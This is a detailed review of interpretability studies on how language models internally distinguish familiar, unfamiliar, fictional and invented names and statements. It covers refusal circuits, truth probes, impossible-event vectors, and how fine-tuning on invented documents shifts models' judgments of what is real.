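Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

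This circuit treats a name as unfamiliar until something in the model recognizes it. The graph contains no separate state for people who do not exist, so Claude would presumably decline in the same way whether Batkin were invented or an amateur player nobody had written about.

Information about whether an entity exists would also be of little use to the circuit, which decides whether to answer. A good assistant should give Sherlock Holmes's address when asked, since it appears in the stories. If the circuit blocked every name that refers to nothing real, the assistant could not answer questions about novels. An existence marker would be more useful for questions such as whether Holmes could be hired today, where the model needs to explain that he is fictional. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues tested questions of that kind.

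### A familiar author and the wrong paper

The circuit can fail when Claude recognizes a name but can't recall the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Claude replied that it could not name one with confidence.

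Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the question about Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features in the question about Karpathy, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. The most likely explanation is that Claude recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed the default refusal, and then produced a plausible title.

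Claude got the relation between Karpathy and the paper wrong. Both exist, so even a perfect existence marker for people and publications would not have prevented this mistake. The researchers did not trace a case in which the cited paper was invented.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly. The graph includes the differences between the two models as uninterpretable error terms. The researchers also simplified the graphs by hand, removing weaker connections and grouping features that seemed to have related meanings.

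Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. Their examples show that Claude can use a mechanism, but not how often it does. The account of known and unknown names depends mainly on four of these examples, the questions about Jordan, Batkin, Karpathy and Batson.

The method also keeps the attention patterns from the original model fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to one name more than another. Ferrando and colleagues found that these differences in attention account for a large part of the effect in Gemma. The two studies may describe different parts of a similar mechanism, but they used different models and methods, and nobody has shown that the features correspond.

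### Whether models use the latents at their normal strength

Both studies used unusually strong interventions, which may cause effects that never occur in normal use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the latents found by Ferrando and colleagues affect refusals at the values they take on ordinary prompts. They first reproduced the original result in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, where strong steering with the unknown latent again produced many refusals. However, changing the latent's value within its natural range barely affected how often the model refused.

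They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the latent's value from one question to the other. They express the result as a fraction of the natural difference between the two kinds of question:

installation strength = (refusal rate after copying − original refusal rate) / natural difference

Suppose a model declines 20 per cent of questions about known entities and 70 per cent of matched questions about unknown ones. If copying the unknown latent's value into the questions about known entities raises refusals to 25 per cent, it reproduces 5 points of the 50-point difference, so the installation strength is 5/50, or 0.1. At a strength of 1, copying the value would reproduce the whole difference.

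Copying the values of either published latent transferred only a small fraction of the difference. A related test used entities with a common name and a rare alias. The model answers more accurately when the question uses the common name, but setting the known latent to its common-name value when the question used the alias did not restore the higher accuracy. Che and Li separately fitted a refusal direction as a control, and it had effects of normal size, which shows that the tests can detect such effects.

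The latents could still have an effect despite these results, because a model could spread the information over many latents, so that changing one does little. Che and Li therefore also tested the direction given by the average difference between the activations for known and unknown entities, which combines everything that distinguishes the two groups on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value from an unknown entity to a known one had a strong effect, but copying it from a known entity to an unknown one had a weak effect. In Gemma 2 2B, copying from unknown to known had the weak effect, and copying from known to unknown had a stronger one.

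Backup mechanisms could explain part of the Llama result. If several components can each trigger a refusal, activating one is enough, but suppressing one changes little. Restoring the direction after disrupting an earlier part of the model should then also restore the refusals, but in Llama it restored few of them. The models evidently represent known and unknown names differently in a way that can affect refusals, but no single latent or direction accounts for whether they normally refuse.

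Che and Li cite two other studies from 2026 that reached similarly cautious conclusions. Galeone and colleagues found that the best direction for detecting fabricated entities can differ from the best one for controlling refusals. Vicentino repeated part of the original work in a Qwen model and found that steering a single feature did not improve how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and that removing several features made the model invent more answers.

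The earlier result from removing the unknown direction need not conflict with these findings. Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream, at every layer and token, while Che and Li changed the latent's value only at the name, in a single layer. The broader change could also affect the later steps that produce a refusal, even if the latent's value at the name matters little.

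### Replacing real names with invented ones

Comparing known and unknown entities can pick up differences between the questions as well as between the names. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by changing only the name. They took real questions from Natural Questions, a large public set of questions, and replaced the entity in each with an invented one of the same kind. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" The replacements came from FictionalQA, a dataset of questions about invented people, places and events.

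The researchers averaged the activations at the last token over 64 questions with invented names, and separately over the 64 matching questions with real names. They call the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, an abstention direction. They used it to steer two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and tested the models on 128 other pairs of questions. A separate model judged whether each answer was an abstention.

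Adding the direction in the middle layers of Qwen3 4B made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect, although the researchers ran that control only once. A direction calculated from invented and real questions that did not share a template had less influence on abstention.

In one example, the researchers asked the Qwen model when the Eco Tough-Guys last had a no-hitter. Without steering, the model replied that this was not a recognized baseball team. After the researchers subtracted the direction, it placed the team in a real league, the American Association, and gave 15 June 2023 as the date.

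Adding the direction made the model abstain more often both on questions about invented names and on questions about real entities, which it should have answered. The direction therefore behaves more like a general tendency to decline than a judgment about whether something exists.

FictionalQA's invented entities are also unfamiliar to the models, so existence and familiarity mostly change together in these pairs. The same templates would give a much better test with famous fictional names as the replacements. A model could then answer a question about the Anduin, a river in Tolkien's books, and researchers could check whether its activations still moved along the abstention direction.

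Another of the paper's examples suggests that a model could describe an entity as fictional and still answer a question about it. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, Qwen replied that Pineworth is not a real nation. The researchers then subtracted a different direction, calculated from clear and ambiguous questions. In its written reasoning, the steered model described Pineworth as a fictional country from the fantasy series *The Chronicles of Thomas Covenant*, and it then said that the series' author, Stephen R. Donaldson, wrote the anthem. This is a single example, and the model's written reasoning may not show how it arrived at the answer.

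Itai and colleagues tested only English questions and two small models, and built their training and test questions in the same way. Their experiments show that the direction influences abstention, but not what it represents. A direction for unfamiliar names, missing knowledge or an intention to decline could have the same effect.

### Other languages and particular people

Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents only in English. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the work to other languages, including Arabic. It reports that the languages share entity features in layers 4 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, and that layer 10 has the most shared features.

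Steering these features worked in Arabic even when the model had the facts wrong. For example, it affected Gemma's answer to an Arabic question about the Eiffel Tower, which the model confidently placed in Dubai. This fits the view that the features respond to a familiar name rather than to accurate knowledge about the entity. The evidence is limited because the post covers only one small model.

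In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons that they could use to control what a model recalls about a given person or place. Not every entity had a reliable neuron of this kind, but popular entities had one more often, which suggests that these neurons depend on how much a model has read about an entity. If so, Sherlock Holmes should be as likely to have one as an equally famous real detective. Such neurons could also supply the first step of the circuit in Claude, where features specific to Michael Jordan activate general features for known entities.

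A model can also lose access to facts it has learned. *MoRFI* (2026) identifies latents that change as researchers fine-tune a model on a growing share of facts that are new to it. Steering with single latents from this set recovered some lost answers, and a better-performing version of the model could also recall 72 to 87 per cent of the recovered facts. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of this knowledge but could not use it. Training may therefore change an internal state that tracks what a model can recall, even if the stored facts and the things they describe stay the same.

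### Whether the latents amount to self-knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues interpret their latents as a possible form of self-knowledge, meaning internal representations of the model's own capabilities. In one version of their abstract, they write that the results suggest models might have self-knowledge. In the version on the conference website, they make the stronger claim that the results show models can have it.

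The best argument for this interpretation is the definition of the two groups. A film counts as known if Gemma can answer questions about it, regardless of how famous it is. A latent that separates the groups therefore carries information about what Gemma can do. If the latent represents this ability, it can't also mark whether a film exists, because existence doesn't depend on the model, while different models may be able to recall facts about different films.

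Lindsey and colleagues think their circuit could support a simple form of knowledge about what Claude knows, but Claude may only be guessing this from how familiar a name is. The question about Karpathy supports the second possibility, because Claude recognized his name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer.

To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need names that a model recognizes but can recall little about. The smallest Bielik model could provide many, since it recognizes famous athletes but seldom describes them correctly. A latent for self-knowledge should classify these athletes as unknown, but a latent for familiarity should classify them as known. The rule that Ferrando and colleagues used does not make this comparison, because the names in their two groups usually differ in both familiarity and how much the model can recall about them.

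They searched separately for latents that distinguish right answers from wrong ones before the model has answered. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text about missing information, including a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation and an announcement of a card game whose platforms were yet to be decided. In those sentences, the people involved did not know the information or had not announced it, whether or not the model had the information. The latent may therefore represent the general idea that something is unknown, which a model can learn from text about other people's ignorance and then apply to its own answers.

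## How models represent statements about fictional and invented things

A statement that contains a name can be true or false, but the name alone can't be either. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, although the real Pacific has no such town. "Norminsk is in Jamoates" combines two names that a program made up, so no story or atlas gives a reason to accept or reject it. If models have an existence marker, it might affect how they represent statements like these.

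### Probes with two answers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Meta's Llama 2 models. They used simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and read the activations near the end of each one. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements, μ⁻, from the average for true ones, μ⁺:

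θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement with activation x then gets the score σ(θ · x), which lies between 0 and 1. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others, and changing a model's activations along a probe's direction could make the model treat a false statement as true.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes detected likely text instead of truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the statement false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across negated statements about cities, so a probe that detected probability would do badly on them.

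This kind of probe gives every statement a score between true and false, including the one about Bikini Bottom. A high score would group the cartoon's geography with facts, and a low score with ordinary mistakes about cities. A score of 0.5 does not solve the problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that it could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot extract the information.

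### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, and false if it supports the negation strongly enough. If neither has enough support, the statement belongs to a third class, "neither". Two-way probes omit this class because they assume that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Under that assumption, the model would have to support either "Norminsk is in Jamoates" or its negation, even if it has learned nothing about either name.

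Their alternative combines three classifiers. One separates true statements from all others, one does the same for false statements and one for the "neither" class. If their rescaled scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class k is:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

For example, scores of 0 for true, 1 for false and 2 for neither give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The probe also uses every token of a statement, because "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until a word such as "Latvia" completes it.

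Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The directions they found for truth and falsehood had a cosine similarity above −1, the value for opposite ends of a single axis. The effective rank, which is 1 for a single axis and 2 for two directions at right angles, was 1.93. Two-way probes that they adapted to allow a "neither" answer still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false.

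They also steered the models just before the end of a statement, to see whether the truth direction affected the right ending more than a random one. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for the three-way probe's direction and 0.16 for the direction computed from averages. These tests used directions for truth, so they do not show whether models use the "neither" direction.

It is also unclear what the "neither" direction represents. Every statement in that class used invented names, so a detector of unfamiliar names would have classified them correctly. Because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately excluded names from fiction, their results do not show how the probe would classify statements about fictional places such as Bikini Bottom.

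### Adding fiction

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added fictional statements to the same three subjects. They took city names from Wikipedia's lists of fictional settlements, and drugs and diseases from similar lists and a book of imaginary illnesses. They took fictional words from Roald Dahl's books and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages made up for the screen. They also kept the earlier statements with invented names, which they call synthetic statements.

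| Subject | True | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Surat is in India | Norminsk is in Jamoates | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean |
| Medicines | Pentobarbital treats insomnia | Alumil treats reticers | The Trump Virus treats Xenovirus Takis-B |
| Words | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich | A dostab is a scencer | A snozzberry is a berry |

The table shortens the wording. Each fictional statement also has a negated version, which makes 700 statements about cities, 804 about medicines and 2,448 about words.

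The label "neither true nor false" is hard to defend for some statements about invented words. A correct translation of a Na'vi word is arguably a true statement about Na'vi, just as "'nariz' means 'nose'" is a true statement about Spanish. The label fits statements about fictional cities better, although many of these cities are set in real places, as Superman's home town of Smallville is in Kansas.

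### Relabelling invented statements as true

Dies and colleagues first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then labelled one more group as true, such as all the synthetic statements, and retrained the probe on the same activations, leaving the language model unchanged. They wanted to see how far the boundary between "true" and "not true" has to move to include the new group, and whether the new boundary excludes some statements that are actually true.

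They call a real truth that the new probe no longer accepts a retraction. The retraction rate is:

retraction rate = accepted truths that the new probe rejects / truths that the original probe accepted

Suppose the original probe accepts 400 true statements, including "Surat is in India". If the retrained probe rejects 20 of them, the retraction rate is 20/400, or 5 per cent.

The first version of the paper covers 16 models, and a later version, retitled *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21. The next table gives each version's retraction rates as percentages, calculated from its counts for all models combined. In the noise condition, the researchers labelled random vectors as true. The later version has two figures in the synthetic column because it uses two synthetic sets, one of them apparently modelled on fictional names.

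| Version and subject | Synthetic | Fictional | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, cities | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| First, medicines | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| First, words | 46.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Later, cities | 0.8 and 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Later, medicines | 3.0 and 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Later, words | 5.1 and 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In the first version, adding synthetic statements caused five to eight times as many retractions as adding fictional ones. In the later version the difference is much smaller, and for cities it is reversed. The additional models cannot explain this, because the 21 models include all 16 original ones, yet the total number of retractions for words after adding synthetic statements fell from 3,233 to 522. The procedure must have changed in a way that greatly affected the results.

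The results also depend on the probe. With a probe based on averages, like Marks and Tegmark's, adding fictional statements changed the most classifications in the first version. In the later version, synthetic statements caused more retractions than fictional ones for all three subjects, at 8 to 9 per cent against 6 per cent for cities. But random noise caused retraction rates of 40 per cent for cities and 79 per cent for words, so Dies and colleagues consider the probe unsuitable for measuring stability.

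They also ran a matching experiment with prompts, in which they gave each model a list of statements as a set of beliefs and checked whether it withdrew earlier judgments that other statements were true. Synthetic statements again frequently caused the most retractions, and the order of the groups stayed largely the same with lists of 100, 50 and 20 statements. This test is closer to ordinary use because the model's own answers change. However, a list that presents meaningless sentences as true may also confuse a model about what to count as true, regardless of how it represents the names.

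The later version supports the claim that unfamiliar statements often disturb judgments about real truths at least as much as familiar fiction does, except for cities with the main probe.

### Distances between the groups

In the first version, Dies and colleagues also compared the groups without a probe, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one group would have to move to match those in another. If one coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 3 in the first group and 3, 4 and 5 in the second, each value has to move by 2, so the distance is 2. The researchers calculated this for every coordinate of the activations at the last token and averaged the results. The next table gives the mean distance from true statements across the 16 models.

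| Group | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Noise | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

Synthetic statements are close to true ones, while fictional statements are far from them. This could explain the retraction rates in the first version. A boundary can include a separate group with little change elsewhere, but it is harder to include statements that lie among the true and false ones.

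Something beyond existence and familiarity evidently distinguishes the fictional statements, possibly information that they come from fiction. Existence alone does not explain the distances, since neither Norminsk nor Bikini Bottom exists. Familiarity alone does not explain them either, because it should place the fictional cities closer to the real ones than the synthetic cities are.

The large distance between fictional statements and the others could have a less interesting explanation. Fictional names have different letter patterns from the other names, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the patterns differ least for cities, where the distance is greatest. The fictional statements also come from a separate dataset. Since the readings come from the last token, a small difference in formatting, such as a missing full stop, could shift the whole group. This is worth checking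 because the fictional cities are further from the true statements than random noise is. The large distance is also absent from both versions of Gemma 2 9B, where fictional statements are close to true and false ones.

### Familiarity or fictionality

Dies and colleagues attribute the differences in stability mainly to familiarity, which they estimate from a model's output probabilities. Fictional cities score almost as high as real ones on this measure, but fictional medicines and words fall between the real and the synthetic ones. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the average familiarity scores for medicines were 0.38 for true statements, 0.06 for fictional ones and 0.03 for synthetic ones.

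This measure is weaker when applied to cities. In "Smallville is located in Kansas", it measures the probability of "Kansas", a real and common name. In the statement about Norminsk, it measures the probability of "Jamoates", a name that a program invented. A fictional city could therefore seem familiar because of its stated location, even if the city's name never appeared in the model's training data.

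The noise condition is also a problem for the explanation. Random vectors are not familiar to a model, but adding them in the first version caused only a few retractions, as adding fictional statements did, so a low retraction rate does not require familiarity. The later result for cities is even harder to explain, because the fictional cities are the most familiar of the fictional groups by this measure but caused more retractions than the synthetic ones.

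The kinds of truths the probes retracted are better evidence for the role of familiarity. Dies and colleagues grouped these statements by their activations and had Claude Sonnet 4 describe what each group had in common. Rare or archaic words, such as "nard" and "ptomaine", came up in 19 of the 21 models. For cities, the groups included little-known places such as Reggane in Algeria. Statements about obscure real things may therefore lie close to statements about invented ones, as one would expect from the Bielik experiments. The descriptions come from a language model, so they are only suggestive.

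Comparing fictional and synthetic statements cannot reveal an existence marker, because such a marker should classify Bikini Bottom and Norminsk the same way, since neither place exists. The comparison also does not establish a marker of fictionality, because the two groups differ in familiarity by design. A model that only encoded how often each name appeared in its training data would also represent them differently.

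A marker of fictionality would have to separate fictional statements from equally familiar real ones. The large distance between real and fictional cities might be evidence of such a marker, but only if it remained after researchers matched the names properly and removed formatting differences. Adding a group of statements about obscure real places, such as "The Wampool is in Cumbria", and relabeling them separately would also help. If they caused as many retractions as the synthetic statements, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. None of these statements directly claims that something is real, but researchers can also apply truth probes to statements that do.

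### How well a belief survives alongside others

Relabelling shows how a whole group of statements affects a probe. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, measures the stability of one belief at a time. It starts from the idea that a stable belief should remain probable when combined with anything else the model does not reject. For a believed statement P, the stability is:

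γ(P) = share of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

The stability of a statement P is the fraction of other statements x for which Pr(P | x) stays above a threshold t. The researchers use every other statement that a three-way probe classifies as true or neither, and they set t to the lowest probability of truth among the statements it classifies as true. To estimate Pr(P | x), they give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply the probe to the model's activations. If "Surat is in India" stays above the threshold with 176 of 200 other statements, its stability is 0.88. Some of the other statements can be invented, so the model may have to process "Given that Norminsk is in Jamoates, Surat is in India".

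Across 12 chat models, the typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. A second way of estimating Pr(P | x) gave values much closer to 1, so the ranking of beliefs is more meaningful than the exact numbers.

The researchers then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and challenged each model about each belief three times, as a disagreeing user might. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, so the evidence for most individual combinations is weak.

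This measure is more closely connected to behaviour than the retraction rate, but it has not yet been applied to fiction, since all its statements in the "neither" class use synthetic names. Adding "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" as a condition would show whether familiar fiction weakens beliefs about real places less than invented statements do.

### Possible and impossible events

Fiction also contains events that could not happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how models represent the difference between possible and impossible events, using four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible, because it breaks a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because yesterday is not the kind of thing one can use.

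For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences that differ only in the relevant detail. They subtracted the activation at the final full stop of one sentence from that of the other and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

For example, h₊ could come from the probable sentence and h₋ from the impossible one. They classified a new pair by checking which sentence's activation had the larger dot product with v.

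In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors classified pairs from other datasets at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and often much better. The vectors came from sentences that break physical laws, but the new pairs also included other kinds of violation, such as the biological impossibility of a person born with two wings. The vectors could also distinguish "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which has the same words. In smaller models, the results were mixed.

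This experiment controls for familiarity better than most studies of how models represent existence. By one estimate, the sentences used to calculate the vectors were about equally common in text across all four categories, so a model could not separate the categories by frequency alone.

The vectors also help to predict people's judgments. Lepori and colleagues used a simple statistical model, fitted to three of the projections, to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 9B as percentages, along with predictions based only on the probability of the sentence.

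| Event | People | Vectors | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The vectors capture some of the disagreement about borderline cases such as staying awake for five days. The vector that separates probable from improbable events follows people's ratings of how likely an event is, while the one that separates impossible from inconceivable events is more closely related to how easily people can picture what a sentence describes.

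Lepori and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes. When they steered Llama 3.2 3B towards impossibility, its continuations of "Someone beat a drum with a" included "cat" and "man in a boat". On average, steering towards impossible events produced more surprising text than steering towards improbable ones, and steering towards inconceivable events produced the most surprising text. But disrupting a model also makes its text more surprising, and some continuations were broken fragments.

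### Impossible events and non-existent things

Whether an event is possible and whether the people in it exist are separate questions, as these four sentences show.

| | Possible event | Impossible event |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | Napoleon drank some tea | Napoleon stayed awake for five years |
| Fictional person | Sherlock Holmes drank some tea | Sherlock Holmes stayed awake for five years |

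The vectors should separate the two columns, and an existence marker should separate the two rows. Lepori and colleagues vary the event in their sentences but usually call the person "someone", so they don't test whether models separate the rows.

Being fictional and being physically impossible may still be correlated in training text, because fictional characters do impossible things far more often than real people do. A model could use this correlation to guess that a wizard or a talking sponge is fictional, but it would not help with most invented names. For example, an invented river called the Ondari could be physically ordinary, like the Anduin in Tolkien's books, which flows downhill to the sea.

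## Whether models judge an entity to be real, before and after training on invented facts

The statements about cartoon towns and impossible events don't show whether a model treats the things they name as real. Researchers can test this directly by asking a model whether a named thing is real and reading the probabilities of the two answers, or by applying a truth probe to a sentence that claims the thing exists. Nutter and colleagues did both with famous real names, known fictional ones and invented ones. They then trained the models on documents about an invented company and repeated the tests.

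### The existence cloze

The first test gives the model a question and the start of its answer, such as "Is tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". It then compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the continuation. Some answers have more tokens than others, so the researchers adjust for length by taking a root. If an answer c has |c| tokens, its adjusted probability is:

P̃(c) = P(c)^(1/|c|)

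The score for the entity is the share that belongs to "real":

p = P̃(real) / [P̃(real) + P̃(fictional)]

The full stop counts as part of the answer. Suppose "real." and "fictional." have two tokens each, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.0016 and 0.0001. Because there are two tokens, the score uses the square roots, 0.04 and 0.01, which gives 0.04/0.05, or 80 per cent. Without the square roots it would be 94 per cent, so using them moves scores towards 50 per cent.

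Nutter and colleagues averaged each entity's scores over seven wordings and several system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's question. Reality separation is the mean score of real entities minus the mean score of a group of nonexistent ones. In Qwen3-14B, the mean was 92.9 per cent for real entities, 8.1 for known fiction and 5.5 for invented names, giving separations of 84.8 and 87.4 points. In Llama 3.3 70B, the separation was 86.5 points for known fiction and 78.0 for invented names.

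The 50 real entities include Marie Curie, Iceland and penicillin. The 49 fictional ones include Sherlock Holmes, Narnia and the computer HAL 9000, and the 47 invented ones include Ilse Vantreave, Brindlemoor and Orrenhaus Labs. The models score Holmes clearly lower than Curie. They would score the two about the same if their answers depended only on how often a name appeared in their training data.

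That still doesn't show that a model has an existence marker. A model could call Holmes fictional because it has stored that fact, and call Brindlemoor fictional because the name is unfamiliar. The test includes no obscure real names, such as the Wampool, so it can't show whether a model calls every unfamiliar name fictional.

### How the choice of questions raised the baseline

Nutter and colleagues started with 15 wordings and kept the seven that separated the classes well in both untrained models. Among the rejected wordings, "Is X something that actually exists?" separated real from non-real entities by only 13 points, and "In truth, X is", with "real" and "not real" as the possible endings, did not separate them at all. Some of the rejected wordings probably failed because neither ending continues them naturally. But the researchers measured the high baseline on wordings they had chosen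 for producing one.

They also dropped any entity that an untrained model misjudged, using 50 per cent as the cutoff. This removed four invented names and one fictional one, all because of Llama's answers. Qwen had misjudged none of the candidates, so the choice of wordings affected its baseline more than the removal of names did.

The conversation format matters too. OLMo 3 32B has two chat versions built from the same base model. Before any training on invented documents, the separation of real from invented names was 72.1 points in the ordinary version and 34.8 in the version that reasons before answering. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the lower figure reflects the model's chat format and its handling of reasoning. This seems more likely than the reasoning version being half as good at distinguishing real entities from invented ones.

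Another problem is that the models were often unlikely to write either answer. The median combined probability of the two answers was below 5 per cent for four of the seven wordings in Qwen and five in Llama. The researchers therefore had the models write eight replies to each prompt, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each reply asserted that the thing exists. By this measure, the untrained Qwen separated real from invented names by more than 95 points. The two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across models and training stages, so the cloze is a fair guide to what a model would write, though it gets some of the absolute levels wrong.

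### Forty thousand documents about an AI system that does not exist

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a way to give a model a chosen false belief. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, reports, letters and other documents that treat the false claim as true. They then train the target model to predict this text, much as it learned from real documents in its original training.

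The documents in this experiment describe PRISM-4, an AI system from an invented company, Nexus Research. Each of the four sets contains about 40,000 documents and gives PRISM-4 a different peculiarity, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. One document is a letter from the company to Stanford University about a disputed bill for writing services.

After training, the models treated PRISM-4 and its maker as real. They also became much more likely to treat things the documents never mentioned as real. The table gives mean cloze scores across the four sets, as percentages. "After chat training" means the researchers trained the finished chat model on the documents.

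| Model | Real | PRISM-4 and its maker | Known fiction | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 93 | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| After chat training | 90 | 95 | 52 | 59 |
| Before chat training | 93 | 98 | 30 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 95 | 39 | 8 | 17 |
| After chat training | 94 | 95 | 43 | 71 |
| Before chat training | 95 | 98 | 14 | 29 |

Training Qwen on 40,000 documents about Nexus Research, a fictional technology company, raised its score for a similar company, the Tyrell Corporation of *Blade Runner*, from 3 to 53 per cent. It also raised the score for Harry Potter, who has little in common with Nexus Research, from 1 to 55 per cent. The separation of real from invented names fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points in Qwen and from 78.0 to 22.6 in Llama. Nutter and colleagues call this loss reality drift.

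False claims about the real world can have the same effect. When the researchers trained Qwen on five such claims, one at a time, the average separation from invented names fell to 67.4 points. It was even lower, at 60.3 points, at earlier checkpoints where belief in the claims was somewhat weaker, so the drift does not simply grow with the strength of the new belief.

### Training before the chat stage

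The rows labelled "before chat training" come from a method the paper calls grafting. The researchers train the base model on the documents, work out how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the finished chat model:

θ(grafted) = θ(chat) + Δ(base)

Here θ stands for a model's weights and Δ for the changes to them. The grafted models judged PRISM-4 to be real at least as firmly, but drifted much less. Qwen scored Harry Potter at 25 per cent for being real and the Tyrell Corporation at 18 per cent.

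In a more faithful experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the documents and only then taught it to chat, using 200,000 examples. The resulting model gave PRISM-4 and its maker a score of about 95 per cent. It scored other invented names only 5 points higher than a control model trained on ordinary text instead of the documents did. Training can therefore lead a model to judge one invented company real without making it much more likely to judge other invented names real.

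With OLMo 3, the researchers could also check which stage of chat training matters. Document training after any of three stages cut the separation in the final model from 72.1 points to between 41.8 and 48.7, while the same training before the first stage left it at 69.5. Later document training evidently easily disturbs something the model learns early in chat training, perhaps how to answer questions of this kind.

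Starting every training document with the same tag removes much of the drift. The model can learn to associate the invented material with the tag, which is absent when a user asks a question. With the tag, the Qwen models trained after the chat stage scored known fiction at 25.7 per cent and invented names at 27.7 per cent. These scores are about half what they were without the tag, but still several times higher than the untrained model's. The tag also made the models show PRISM-4's trained peculiarities less strongly.

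The effect also appeared in a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The model drifted when the researchers trained its chat version on the animal welfare documents, and grafting avoided 37 per cent of the loss. The exact figure may not mean much, because it comes from a single training run with one set of documents.

### A truth probe on statements of existence

The second test reads the activations instead of the answers. Nutter and colleagues trained linear truth probes on the untrained model, using 1,600 statements about Spanish vocabulary, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the probes to four statements about each entity E:

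- "E exists in the real world."
- "E is fictional."
- "E exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend."
- "E is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction."

They reversed the scores of the second and fourth statements, so that a high score always favours existence, and averaged all four.

This design cancels out the effect of familiarity alone. If a probe responded only to the name and scored every sentence about a familiar entity at 0.9, for example, the two positive statements would each count as 0.9 and the two reversed ones as 0.1, for an average of 0.5. A difference between groups therefore has to come from how the name combines with the claim.

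Harry Potter exists only in fiction, so a perfect probe would score him 0 on the first two statements and 1 on the last two, an average of 50 per cent. It would give Marie Curie 100 per cent and Brindlemoor 0. While the comparison between real and invented names is clear enough, a score near 50 per cent for known fiction is harder to interpret, because a perfect probe and a useless one would both produce it.

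| Model | Real | PRISM-4 and its maker | Known fiction | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 76 | 47 | 52 | 45 |
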